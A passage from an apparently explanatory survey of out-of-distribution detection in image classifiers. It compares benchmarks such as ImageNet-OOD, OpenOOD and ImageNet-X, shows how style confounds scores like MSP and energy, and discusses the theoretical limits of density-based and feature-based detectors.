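One fix is to take the known and unknown classes from the same collection. ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, and both take their class names from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. In *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) chose unknown classes from ImageNet-21K and sorted them into easy and hard groups by how close they are to the known classes in that hierarchy. The hard group is the SSB-hard dataset that Long and colleagues used in their probe.

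*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* used this benchmark to compare MSP with energy and Max-Logit (the largest logit). On the hard classes, all three had an AUROC of about 75%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar classes, energy reached 87.0% and Max-Logit 86.7%, compared with 80.5% for MSP. Energy and Max-Logit were therefore better than MSP at detecting new styles but not new classes.

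Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed full-spectrum detection, which penalises detectors for flagging familiar classes in a new style. Those images count as normal, and only new classes count as OOD. For their digit classifier, they added 9,298 digits from another handwriting dataset and 26,032 house numbers to the 10,000 ordinary test digits. The house numbers come from SVHN, which is a standard OOD dataset for CIFAR-10 but counts as normal here.

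| OOD images | MSP, standard test | MSP, full-spectrum | Energy, standard test | Energy, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 88.8% | 32.5% | 99.7% | 25.5% |
| Clothes | 99.4% | 39.7% | 99.9% | 37.6% |
| Textures | 99.3% | 64.3% | 99.9% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 98.7% | 52.2% | 99.9% | 51.0% |

The added digits make up 78% of the normal images, so they dominate the full-spectrum results. The ordinary digits alone account for about 22 of energy's 25.5 points on letters, which means an added digit almost always got a higher anomaly score than a letter. A small network trained only on MNIST probably misreads many house numbers, so some of these alarms may be useful for detecting failures, but they don't help find new symbols.

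Yang, Zhou and Liu tried to remove style from the score by dividing the probability of the network's final features by the probability of its first-layer statistics, much as Ren and colleagues had divided out GC-content. Their score, SEM, averaged 88% on letters and clothes in the full-spectrum test. But it doesn't seem to work generally. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, it averaged 42% on three tests with new classes from the CIFAR datasets, where MSP averaged 92%.

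*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a public benchmark covering about 40 methods. With ImageNet-1K as the reference, its near-OOD group contains SSB-hard and NINCO, a manually curated dataset, and its far-OOD group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The benchmark groups these datasets by how well detectors did on them, because closeness in meaning is hard to define for 1,000 varied classes. "Near" therefore means "hard to detect", and a dataset could be hard to detect because either its content or its appearance is similar to ImageNet's.

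Detectors had improved much more on the far group. ASH, which discards most of the network's activations before computing energy, had the best score there, 95.7% compared with 85.2% for MSP. On the near group, ASH led MSP by only 78.2% to 76.0%.

Zhang and colleagues then ran a full-spectrum test, in which corrupted, restyled and newly collected photos of the known classes also counted as normal. Most methods lost more than 10 points on the near group, and MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Training on altered copies of the photos helped. One such method, AugMix, raised the AUROC of SHE from 61% to 70%. SHE scores an image by comparing its features with those of training images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied training images lead the network to rely on features that determine the label.

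### How ImageNet-OOD was built

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky wanted images of new classes that otherwise resemble ImageNet-1K as closely as possible. They started from ImageNet-21K, because the same collection process produced both datasets, and removed ambiguous classes in stages.

They first removed the 1,000 known classes along with all broader and narrower WordNet categories. Earlier benchmarks had mistakenly kept some of these categories. ImageNet-O, for example, treats "pastry dough" as new, although ImageNet-1K has the class "dough". They then removed everything under "organism", because WordNet categorizes living things inconsistently and doesn't, for instance, place cattle under "herbivore". This left 5,074 candidate classes.

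Checking every candidate against every known class would have taken about five million comparisons. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore considered only "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with a known class. The sisters of "microwave" include "oven" and "coffee maker". This left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs. They chose 1,000 of the candidates by looking at example images, avoiding pairs such as violas and violins, which people often can't tell apart in photos.

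Next, they removed disputed cases like the cat shown to a classifier of dogs and vehicles. Finally, they inspected the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet-1K in a network's features and dropped the class "aqualung", because nearly all its photos show a scuba diver, which is a known class. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, or about 50 per class. The manual selection took 20 hours and a final review took six.

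### New classes against new styles

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. MSP, energy and Max-Logit use the logits, and Max-Cosine compares the direction of an image's features with the direction for each class. The other five draw on the features in the layer before the logits. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they are:

- KNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images.
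- ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of feature patterns that are rare in training.
- ReAct, which caps unusually large activations.
- ASH-B, a version of ASH.

Each column heading in the table lists the new classes first, then the images that count as normal. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the 13 networks.

| Score | OpenImage-O vs ordinary photos | ImageNet-OOD vs ordinary photos | ImageNet-OOD vs renditions (ImageNet-R) | ImageNet-OOD vs sketches | ImageNet-OOD vs corrupted photos |
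|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% | 55.5% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 52.3% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% | 51.5% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 55.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 43.6% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% | 46.4% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% | 41.4% |
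| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% | 51.5% |

When the normal images are renditions or sketches of familiar classes, all nine scores perform below chance. Energy gets 38.9%, which means that in 61% of pairs, a rendition of a familiar object gets a higher anomaly score than an ordinary photo of a new object. MSP comes closest to chance, at 48.0%, while ViM falls to 35.9%.

This test compares new classes with restyled images of familiar classes, so a result below chance indicates that style affected the scores more than the new classes did. The new classes still had an effect, since six of the nine scores distinguished them from ordinary photos of familiar classes with an AUROC of about 80%.

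Detectors also flag many renditions that the classifier labels correctly. These are false alarms whether the goal is to find new classes or wrong answers, so they can't be defended on the grounds that classifiers mislabel many renditions. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many *correctly labelled* images it also flagged. MSP flagged 18% of the correctly labelled ordinary photos and 42% of the correctly labelled renditions. The figures were 19% and 61% for energy, and 22% and 69% for ViM.

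The first two columns suggest that progress on earlier benchmarks came partly from detecting differences in appearance. ASH-B leads MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, and ViM's lead shrinks from 4.3 points to zero. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that, where these scores disagreed most with MSP, ViM tended to flag images that resemble textures and ASH-B images containing text. OpenImage-O, which comes from a different photo collection, appears to have more images that look unlike ImageNet-1K.

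But the two datasets may also differ in how close their classes are to the known ones. ImageNet-OOD contains only sister classes, whereas OpenImage-O had no such restriction. MSP did 4.8 points worse on ImageNet-OOD than on OpenImage-O. The newer scores may therefore have lost some of their lead because the classes were harder rather than because the surface clues were gone.

### Three checks on what the scores respond to

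Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also tried to compare new classes and new styles at equal visual distance from the reference data. They measured how far each image in ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R was from its closest ImageNet-1K photo, using the features of a network trained without labels on a separate photo collection. They divided each dataset into 100 groups of images at similar distances, computed an AUROC for each group against ordinary photos, and fitted a line for each dataset:

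AUROC = α + β · distance

The intercept α measures the dataset's effect apart from distance. For energy, its 95% confidence interval was 0.850 to 0.874 for renditions and 0.755 to 0.779 for new classes, so new styles were easier to detect than new classes at the same measured distance. The intervals for ViM and ReAct didn't overlap either, but those for MSP did. The result depends on the features used to measure distance. Training without labels often teaches a network to ignore changes in colour and sharpness, so these distances may understate how different the renditions look.

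The second check used a single photo of an ostrich. A classifier labelled it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct each rated it as more normal than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP still rated the photo as more normal than 95% of ImageNet-OOD images. That share fell to 84% for energy and to about 61% for ViM and ReAct. One photo can't establish how often zooming has this effect.

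For the third check, the researchers applied seven of the scores to five networks with random weights. They argue that a good detector should perform at chance here, because the networks had not learned any classes. Instead, the scores flagged heavily blurred photos as OOD (AUROC above 50%) and rated noisy photos as normal (AUROC below 50%). They also tended to rate the renditions as normal. The pattern for corrupted photos largely held for two other network designs.

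This check shows that image statistics can affect the scores even when the network is untrained. It doesn't measure how much of a trained network's score comes from them, since training changes how the network responds to blur and noise. The check also provides some of the best evidence for the quality of ImageNet-OOD. The untrained networks separated its images from ImageNet-1K at about chance, which suggests that the two sets have similar low-level statistics.

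### Why does Max-Logit win one test and lose the other?

On ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit is slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes, with an AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8%, but worse at detecting failures, with 84.1% against 86.9%. Both tests count images of new classes as targets, so the difference must come from images of familiar classes that the classifier gets wrong.

Suppose a blurry photo of a violin has a logit of 12.5 for "cello" and 12 for "violin", while a photo of an anvil, a new class, has top logits of 6.5 and 6. If all the other logits are much lower, the MSP is about 0.62 for both photos. Max-Logit gives 12.5 for the violin and 6.5 for the anvil, so it flags the anvil first. This helps to find new classes, but Max-Logit treats the violin as normal even though the classifier called it a cello.

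Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found this pattern in real data. The table gives the probability that the first kind of photo gets a lower anomaly score than the second.

| Comparison | MSP | Max-Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and correctly labelled vs new class | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| Familiar but mislabelled vs new class | 54.7% | 61.8% |
| Familiar and correctly labelled vs familiar but mislabelled | 86.4% | 77.7% |

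The AUROC for new classes is an average of the first two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. With an accuracy of 76%, which is typical of a ResNet-50, it is

0.76 × 86.9% + 0.24 × 54.7% = 79.2% for MSP

0.76 × 86.3% + 0.24 × 61.8% = 80.4% for Max-Logit

Max-Logit's entire gain in out-of-distribution detection comes from treating photos of familiar classes as familiar even when the classifier mislabels them. Failure detection is meant to catch those errors, so the same behaviour counts against Max-Logit there, as the last row of the table shows.

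Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky conclude that modern detectors bring no practical benefit over MSP for either goal. This is fair for failure detection but a little harsh for finding new classes. A detector of new classes *should* accept a familiar object even if the classifier mislabels it, so Max-Logit's improvement for that goal is real, though small.

### What ImageNet-OOD leaves out

The biggest gap in ImageNet-OOD is living things. Despite the rule against organisms, the published class list includes some people and plants, such as "nurse", "astronaut" and "avocado", but it has no animals, so the dataset can't test whether a detector would notice a new species of deer. The lack of animals may also create a new confound. About 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes are animals, so a detector that gave all animals low anomaly scores would beat chance on ImageNet-OOD without recognising anything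 as new.

Using one image collection keeps the source constant, but the results may not carry over to medical scans or satellite images, where new content and new appearance can be related differently.

The 13 networks are also old designs. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, vision transformers were about five points more accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, but they were no better at OOD detection overall. Results in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) suggest that poor image quality also hurts detection with transformers. When test images were heavily corrupted, MSP's AUROC fell from 80% to 57% on one small transformer and from 84% to 63% on another. Energy's AUROC fell from 85% to 61% on the first and from 90% to 68% on the second. Energy still scored higher than MSP on both, so corruption doesn't always reverse their ranking.

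### Benchmarks for vision-language models

CLIP and similar models learn from images paired with text, and can classify an image by comparing it with written class names. Changing the class name "dog" to "animal" would therefore probably change CLIP's anomaly score for a cat, though it would make no difference to an ordinary classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. CLIP's training data also probably included many of the supposedly unknown classes, so they are new only in the sense that the user's list doesn't include them.

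Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP was much better than an ordinary transformer of the same size at detecting far-OOD images, including in the full-spectrum test. It had no clear advantage on near-OOD images, although few detection methods worked with CLIP at the time.

Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine newer CLIP-based methods in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their ImageNet-X benchmark splits a single dataset, ImageNet-1K, into 500 known and 500 unknown classes. They grouped classes by their direct parent in WordNet and divided each group evenly between known and unknown, so dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are unknown. The unknown classes include animals, unlike those in ImageNet-OOD.

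A second benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, adds restyled, corrupted and newly collected images to both the familiar and the unfamiliar classes. This is an important improvement on earlier full-spectrum tests, which restyled only the familiar classes, so a detector that responded to style scored worse than chance. Because the styles in ImageNet-FS-X are similar across the two groups, responding to style mostly adds noise to a detector's scores.

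The table gives AUROCs for five of the nine methods. MCM is essentially MSP adapted to CLIP. NegLabel, CLIPN and NegPrompt also use text or prompts that represent things outside the known classes. CoOp learns its prompts from a few example images per class.

| Method | Common far-OOD datasets | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Wildlife cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 74.3% | 68.8% | 76.4% |
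| NegLabel | 94.8% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 78.7% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 61.6% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 76.6% | 69.4% | 71.4% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 57.6% |

All nine methods scored between 90% and 95% on the common datasets but between 67% and 81% on ImageNet-X. NegLabel ranked first on the common datasets and eighth on ImageNet-X, so a high rank on the usual benchmarks did not reliably indicate how well a method detects closely related classes. Adding new styles lowered each method's score by another 4 to 7 points but hardly changed the ranking (the rank correlation between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X was 0.90).

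These drops are smaller than MSP's 15-point loss in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test, but that is little evidence about whether CLIP is more robust, because only OpenOOD's test requires detectors to separate changes in style from new content. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* provides some evidence that corruption is still a problem for CLIP-based detectors. A method that adapts to test images as they arrive beat the best existing detector by 12 points of AUROC under corruption.

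For a third benchmark, Noda and colleagues used wildlife photos from camera traps, treating 91 classes as known and the rest as unknown. Some of the photos come from camera locations absent from the training data, which makes the test close to the ecologists' problem. The ranking changed again, and NegPrompt, the best method on ImageNet-X, was the worst of the nine. Without extra training, CLIP identified only 8% to 15% of the known animals correctly, so its difficulty in detecting unknown ones is unsurprising. However, learning from a few examples raised CoOp's accuracy to about 41%, while its AUROC stayed below MCM's. On satellite photos of land use, all nine methods scored between 51% and 56%, barely above chance.

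*OODBench* tests vision-language models on common objects that are marginal to a scene or have an unusual form. It doesn't use new classes, on the grounds that the models' training data cover an open-ended range of concepts. To find these objects, the researchers used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name matched the image. An object became a candidate if its score was very low or another name scored higher, and it went into the hard set if this happened with both models.

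They then asked chatbots whether each image contained the object. GPT-4o answered 92% of questions correctly on ordinary examples and 65% on hard ones, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 91% to 64%. The newest models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better. The researchers also selected the hard examples because they confused two related models, so some drop was to be expected. The results show that everyday objects can cause many errors without any new class, but not whether a detector could have warned of those errors, because the benchmark grades the chatbots' answers and not an anomaly score.

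## Can a model trained only on known classes recognise unknown ones?

The best scoring formulas had an AUROC of only about 80% on ImageNet-OOD, whose photos show new classes but otherwise resemble the reference data. Li and colleagues, in the 2025 paper with the airplane example, argue that a classifier trained only on known classes often lacks the information that any formula would need. A less pessimistic explanation is that researchers haven't found the right formula yet.

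They argue that the common scores don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training. Logit-based scores, such as MSP, measure how unsure the model is about which known label applies. These scores beat chance because new classes often have unusual features or uncertain labels, but they miss the many new inputs that have neither.

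### Features that training never required

A network that separates airplanes, cats and trucks can recognise cats by their fur or ears. Its training doesn't require it to represent how cats differ from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on these three classes from CIFAR-10, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they gave it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

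Logits can't make up for this, because the network computes them from the same features. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Both results fit Long and colleagues' claim, in their account of the semantic difference space, that training makes a classifier ignore whatever doesn't separate its classes.

A classifier with 1,000 classes needs many more features, so these examples may exaggerate the problem. To estimate its size, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, much like Long and colleagues' probe, on the features of both known and new images. This "oracle" stands in for the best possible feature-based detector, and they call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC "irreducible error". On ImageNet-OOD, this error was still over 5% with the largest model tested, a version of DINOv2 trained without labels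 on a huge collection of internet images.

What a classifier learns may also affect which foreign objects it helps detect in familiar kinds of image. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on X-rays, and then added small squares to the test images. Changing the squares from bright to dark lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by an average of 6.3%. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones. In a similar test with a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink marks than for black ones.

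The classifier's training can't be the whole explanation, though, because some detectors that don't use the classifier, such as Deep SVDD, also did worse on colours unlike those of the lesions.

### Finding the relevant features

A detector may perform poorly even when the features contain the difference between known and new classes. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and a new class shifts the average of just one of them by 3. Scoring inputs by their distance from the known average along that feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.97. Adding up the squared distances along all 100 features lowers the AUROC to about 0.67, because random variation in the other 99 obscures the shift.

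Li and colleagues found a similar effect in four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. They found the main directions of variation across known and new images together, then kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

A real detector can't make this selection, because the best directions depend on which new images arrive. With one of the transformers, using the 32 main directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, which try to discount irrelevant features using ID data alone, helped little or not at all with the transformers.

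Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, gives a mathematical reason. Suppose the known and new inputs have features with the same covariance matrix Σ, and their averages differ by a vector Δ. If the detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from a single centre, its AUROC depends on Δ only through

‖Σ^(−1/2) Δ‖

which is the size of the shift relative to normal variation. The direction of the shift makes no difference. A linear classifier that has seen both groups can instead look along the direction that separates them best.

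Balachandran compared detectors fitted only to ID data with linear classifiers trained on both ID and OOD data, in 19 settings with images, text and documents. The classifiers had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. For most near-OOD data, the best detector was only modestly worse, with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.10 lower. The largest gap was 0.29, for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the best detector reached only 0.595.

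### An uncertain label is not a new class

A model may give a photo of a cat beside a dog a probability of 50% for each label, because both are correct. Many ImageNet photos show several objects. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find them, and confirmed that models were more uncertain about these photos than about other photos of known classes. When they compared only these photos with ImageNet-OOD, logit-based scores had an AUROC of around 0.6, which means they largely failed to separate photos with several correct labels from photos with none.

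The opposite error is a confident answer about something new. Logit-based scores performed at about chance when separating the striped patterns class in the Textures dataset from ordinary ImageNet photos. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, so it accepted about two thirds of the OOD images as normal.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. With MNLI as the reference, the FPR@95 of logit-based scores was 95% to 96% on SNLI and 83% to 88% on QNLI. The SNLI result is weak evidence of a dangerous failure, because SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI and the model can still answer correctly. QNLI is a better example because it has a different task, which is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

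### Do the usual remedies help?

Combining feature-based and logit-based scores can help when they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues tested two combinations, ViM and a simple sum of MSP and the Mahalanobis distance. The sum improved detection of Textures for some models, but neither method was consistently better than the single scores on other datasets. A combined score can't separate a new class from an old one with the same features, because the two also have the same logits.

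Another remedy, outlier exposure, adds a set of unrelated images to training and teaches the classifier to be unsure about them. The training loss becomes

L = (average loss on ID data) + α · (average loss on outliers)

where the target for each outlier gives every known class the same probability, and α sets the strength of the second term. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new classes in CIFAR-10 tests, though not of MNIST digits, which look very unlike the outlier photos. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy under surface shift by over 10%. This is a serious cost for any developer who wants the classifier to handle such shifts.

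In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found the same trade-off and a way to avoid it. In their method, DUL, the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. For two classes, the parameters (90, 10) and (9, 1) both give an average prediction of 90% and 10%, but the second distribution is much more spread out. DUL increases the spread for outliers while keeping the average prediction roughly the same. The spread can then serve as the anomaly score without lowering the classifier's confidence in its predictions.

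The results below are for CIFAR-10, with two alternative sets of outliers.

| Training | Outliers | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, scored by MSP | None | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | ImageNet-RC | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Outlier exposure | TIN-597 | 95.9% | 80.5% | 11.6% |
| DUL | ImageNet-RC | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |
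| DUL | TIN-597 | 96.1% | 87.9% | 6.9% |

The loss of accuracy under noise therefore comes from a particular training target, not from outliers as such. It also depends on the data. With 200 ImageNet classes as the reference, accuracy under noise was 74.8% both before and after outlier exposure, but FPR@95 improved only from 58% to 54%.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods use disagreement between plausible models. If one network confidently labels a dog as a cat and another confidently labels it as a truck, their disagreement reveals uncertainty that neither shows alone. This uncertainty, called epistemic, comes from limited data. Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as ID data accumulate, although new classes don't become any less common. They tested this with a Bayesian linear layer on top of a fixed network, trained to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD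 detection worsened until it was close to a single model's.

The objection is strongest for a small model like this one. A large network can often fit the same ID data in many ways that make different predictions on other inputs, so an ensemble of large networks might still disagree about a new class. But its members could also all classify a dog as a cat for the same reason.

The most direct remedy is to add an "unknown" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

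They also tested 12 models of different sizes. Larger models trained on more data generally did better, but on ImageNet-OOD the best of six scores was always below the oracle. Using OOD images to choose the most relevant features closed much of this gap, so irrelevant features were still a problem at larger scale.

### Why a model of p(x) is not enough

A generative model avoids class labels altogether and estimates p(x), the probability density of the reference data. But the developer wants to know how likely x is to be OOD. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

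p(OOD|x) / p(ID|x) = [p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID)] · [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

The last factor is the same for every input, so the best way to rank inputs is by the likelihood ratio p(x|OOD) / p(x|ID). A perfect model of the reference data provides only the denominator, p(x|ID).

Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. An ID input X comes from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an OOD input Y comes from N(2,1). The exact ID density is proportional to exp(−x²/2), so it falls with distance from zero, and the anomaly score is in effect |x|. Its AUROC is

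P(|Y| > |X|) = P(Y² − X² > 0) = P((Y − X)(Y + X) > 0)

Both Y − X and Y + X are normal with mean 2 and variance 2. Their covariance is Var(Y) − Var(X) = 0, and because they are jointly normal, this makes them independent. Each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) ≈ 0.9214, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). Their product is positive if both are positive or both are negative, so

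AUROC (exact density) = 0.9214² + 0.0786² ≈ 0.855

The likelihood ratio is

exp(−(x − 2)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(2x − 2)

This always rises with x, so it ranks inputs by x itself:

AUROC (likelihood ratio) = P(Y > X) = Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921

The difference comes from negative numbers. The values 2 and −2 have the same ID density, so the first score is the same for both. But 2 is about 7 times more likely under the OOD distribution than under the ID one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely.

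A worse model of the ID data can be a better detector. If the model wrongly puts the ID mean at −1, the AUROC rises from 0.855 to 0.919, and Li and colleagues note that it approaches its maximum as the mean goes to minus infinity. This works only because the OOD data lie on the positive side. If they came from N(−2,1), the correct model would still reach 0.855, but the model with a mean of −1 would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, since the two distributions would be mirror images around −1. Exact density is therefore a reasonable hedge when nothing is known about the OOD data, but knowing where they lie can make a better detector possible.

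*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) argues that density also depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. For example, replacing each x with Φ(x) keeps all the information but spreads the ID data evenly between 0 and 1. Every input then has the same ID density, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The likelihood ratio doesn't change, because the replacement multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

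An alternative is to flag inputs that are atypical rather than improbable. When d is large, nearly all points from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions have a length close to √d, so the origin is atypical even though it has the highest density. But Li and colleagues point out that the origin looks typical if one instead measures the average of the coordinates, which is close to zero for most points. This approach therefore still requires someone to decide which property matters.

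The same problem arises with real images. Li and colleagues modelled the features of ImageNet photos as one normal distribution per class. When they replaced the measured covariance with a cruder one, the model fitted the ID data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better. In another test, an image generator trained only on ImageNet-1K often restored noisy texture photos accurately, so its error was too low to identify them as new.

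*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) shows that density can still work well on suitable features. A density model of CIFAR-10 pixels gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, but a model of a trained classifier's features did not. With ImageNet-1K as the reference, density had an average AUROC of 93.2% on features from DINOv2, but only 63.8% on features from MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Distance to the nearest training images did about as well on DINOv2 features (93.1%) and slightly better on MAE features (66.6%), so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of score.

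### Domain feature collapse

Classifiers trained on a narrow kind of image can fail to detect OOD images even when those images look nothing like the training data. A network that sorts colon tissue into types doesn't need to represent that its inputs are tissue slides, because all of them are. *Domain Feature Collapse*, from December 2025, offers a theory of why classifiers lose this information.

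The theory divides an input x into domain features x_d, which show what kind of image it is, and class features x_y, which determine the label. It assumes that the two are independent. The network turns x into a representation z, and training minimises

I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another and is zero if they are independent. The first term penalises a complicated representation, the second rewards information about the label y, and β balances them. If all training images share one domain, keeping x_d in z increases the first term without adding any information about y. The best representation that still determines the label therefore contains no information about the domain (I(x_d; z) = 0).

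Ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimise this quantity, and the researchers accept that real networks may compress their inputs only partly. They tested 11 narrow datasets, including satellite photos, playing cards and diseased leaves, and held out a third of the classes in each to serve as unknown classes. The table gives the average FPR@95 for a fine-tuned ResNet-50, excluding one dataset of rocks.

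| Detector | New classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned features | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, frozen DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

For the colon tissue classifier, MSP accepted 38% of handwritten digits and 96% of texture photos. This supports the claim that narrow training harms detection of other domains. But the Mahalanobis distance rejected most images from other domains, so the features must have kept much of the domain information, and the collapse was only partial. The researchers say they didn't measure I(x_d; z) directly.

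The proposed remedy first rejects images far from the training data in DINOv2's feature space, then applies an ordinary detector that uses the fine-tuned classifier. The filter works well on images from other domains if the training data are clean. In the rock dataset, outliers such as a photo of a marble countertop made it so permissive that it let through 52.5% of images from other domains. The filter doesn't meaningfully improve detection of new classes within the same domain, so a pathologist could use it to catch a misfiled X-ray but not to find a new type of tissue.

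Researchers had seen a related problem earlier. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes "feature collapse", in which a network maps new inputs to the same region of feature space as familiar ones. One remedy requires distances between features to stay in proportion to distances between inputs, within a lower and an upper limit K_L and K_U:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

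The lower limit prevents different inputs from being mapped to the same point. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that this constraint reduced feature collapse, whereas training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent it. But preserving distances between images doesn't ensure that those distances reflect differences in meaning, since two photos of the same cat can differ in more pixels than a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog.

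### How far does the argument reach?

The argument applies most directly to a network trained only on the known classes, but many current systems start from a model pretrained on far more than those classes. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, without further training. They fitted one Mahalanobis distance to images from 200 ImageNet classes, ignoring the labels. AUROC rose from 71% to 87% on SSB-hard and from 70% to 91% on NINCO between the smallest and largest of three model sizes. The choice of detector also mattered less with larger models. A more complex detector averaged 9 points below the Mahalanobis distance with the smallest model but less than 1 point below it with the largest.

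These are large improvements on difficult tests, but they don't show that a model can recognise classes unlike anything in its training. Like CLIP, DINOv3 was probably trained on images of many of the supposedly new objects. Li and colleagues found direct evidence that such exposure helps. Among 54 models, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-OOD classes, were much better at detecting those classes, although their accuracy on the known classes was hardly different. This is still useful to a developer if the pretraining data cover the kind of new input expected, but they may not cover a rare disease.

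An "unknown" class can also work well when developers know roughly what to expect. For instance, a factory might collect photos of empty conveyor belts and blocked lenses and train its classifier to reject them. The experiment with cups and bottles supports this use, but the result with hamsters shows why such training can't be relied on for inputs the developers didn't anticipate.

The oracle results require more caution because a linear classifier can only rank inputs along one direction. If ID features cluster around 0 and OOD features are split evenly between −5 and 5, a linear oracle has an AUROC of about 0.5, while distance from zero separates the groups almost perfectly. The "irreducible" error of over 5% is therefore a limit on linear separation, estimated for one network's final features. A nonlinear detector, or one that uses earlier layers or a different network, could do better.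 In one of Balachandran's text settings, the Mahalanobis distance on the network's ordinary features had an AUROC of 0.940, higher than the 0.918 of a linear oracle that used a different set of measurements from the same network.

A high oracle score doesn't show that a class is new, either. Balachandran found a benchmark that counted memos as OOD even though the network had been trained on them. A linear oracle separated memos from other documents perfectly, because they are a distinct type of document. The detector fitted to ID data had an AUROC of only 0.326, since it correctly treated memos as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911.

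## What do these detectors respond to in text?

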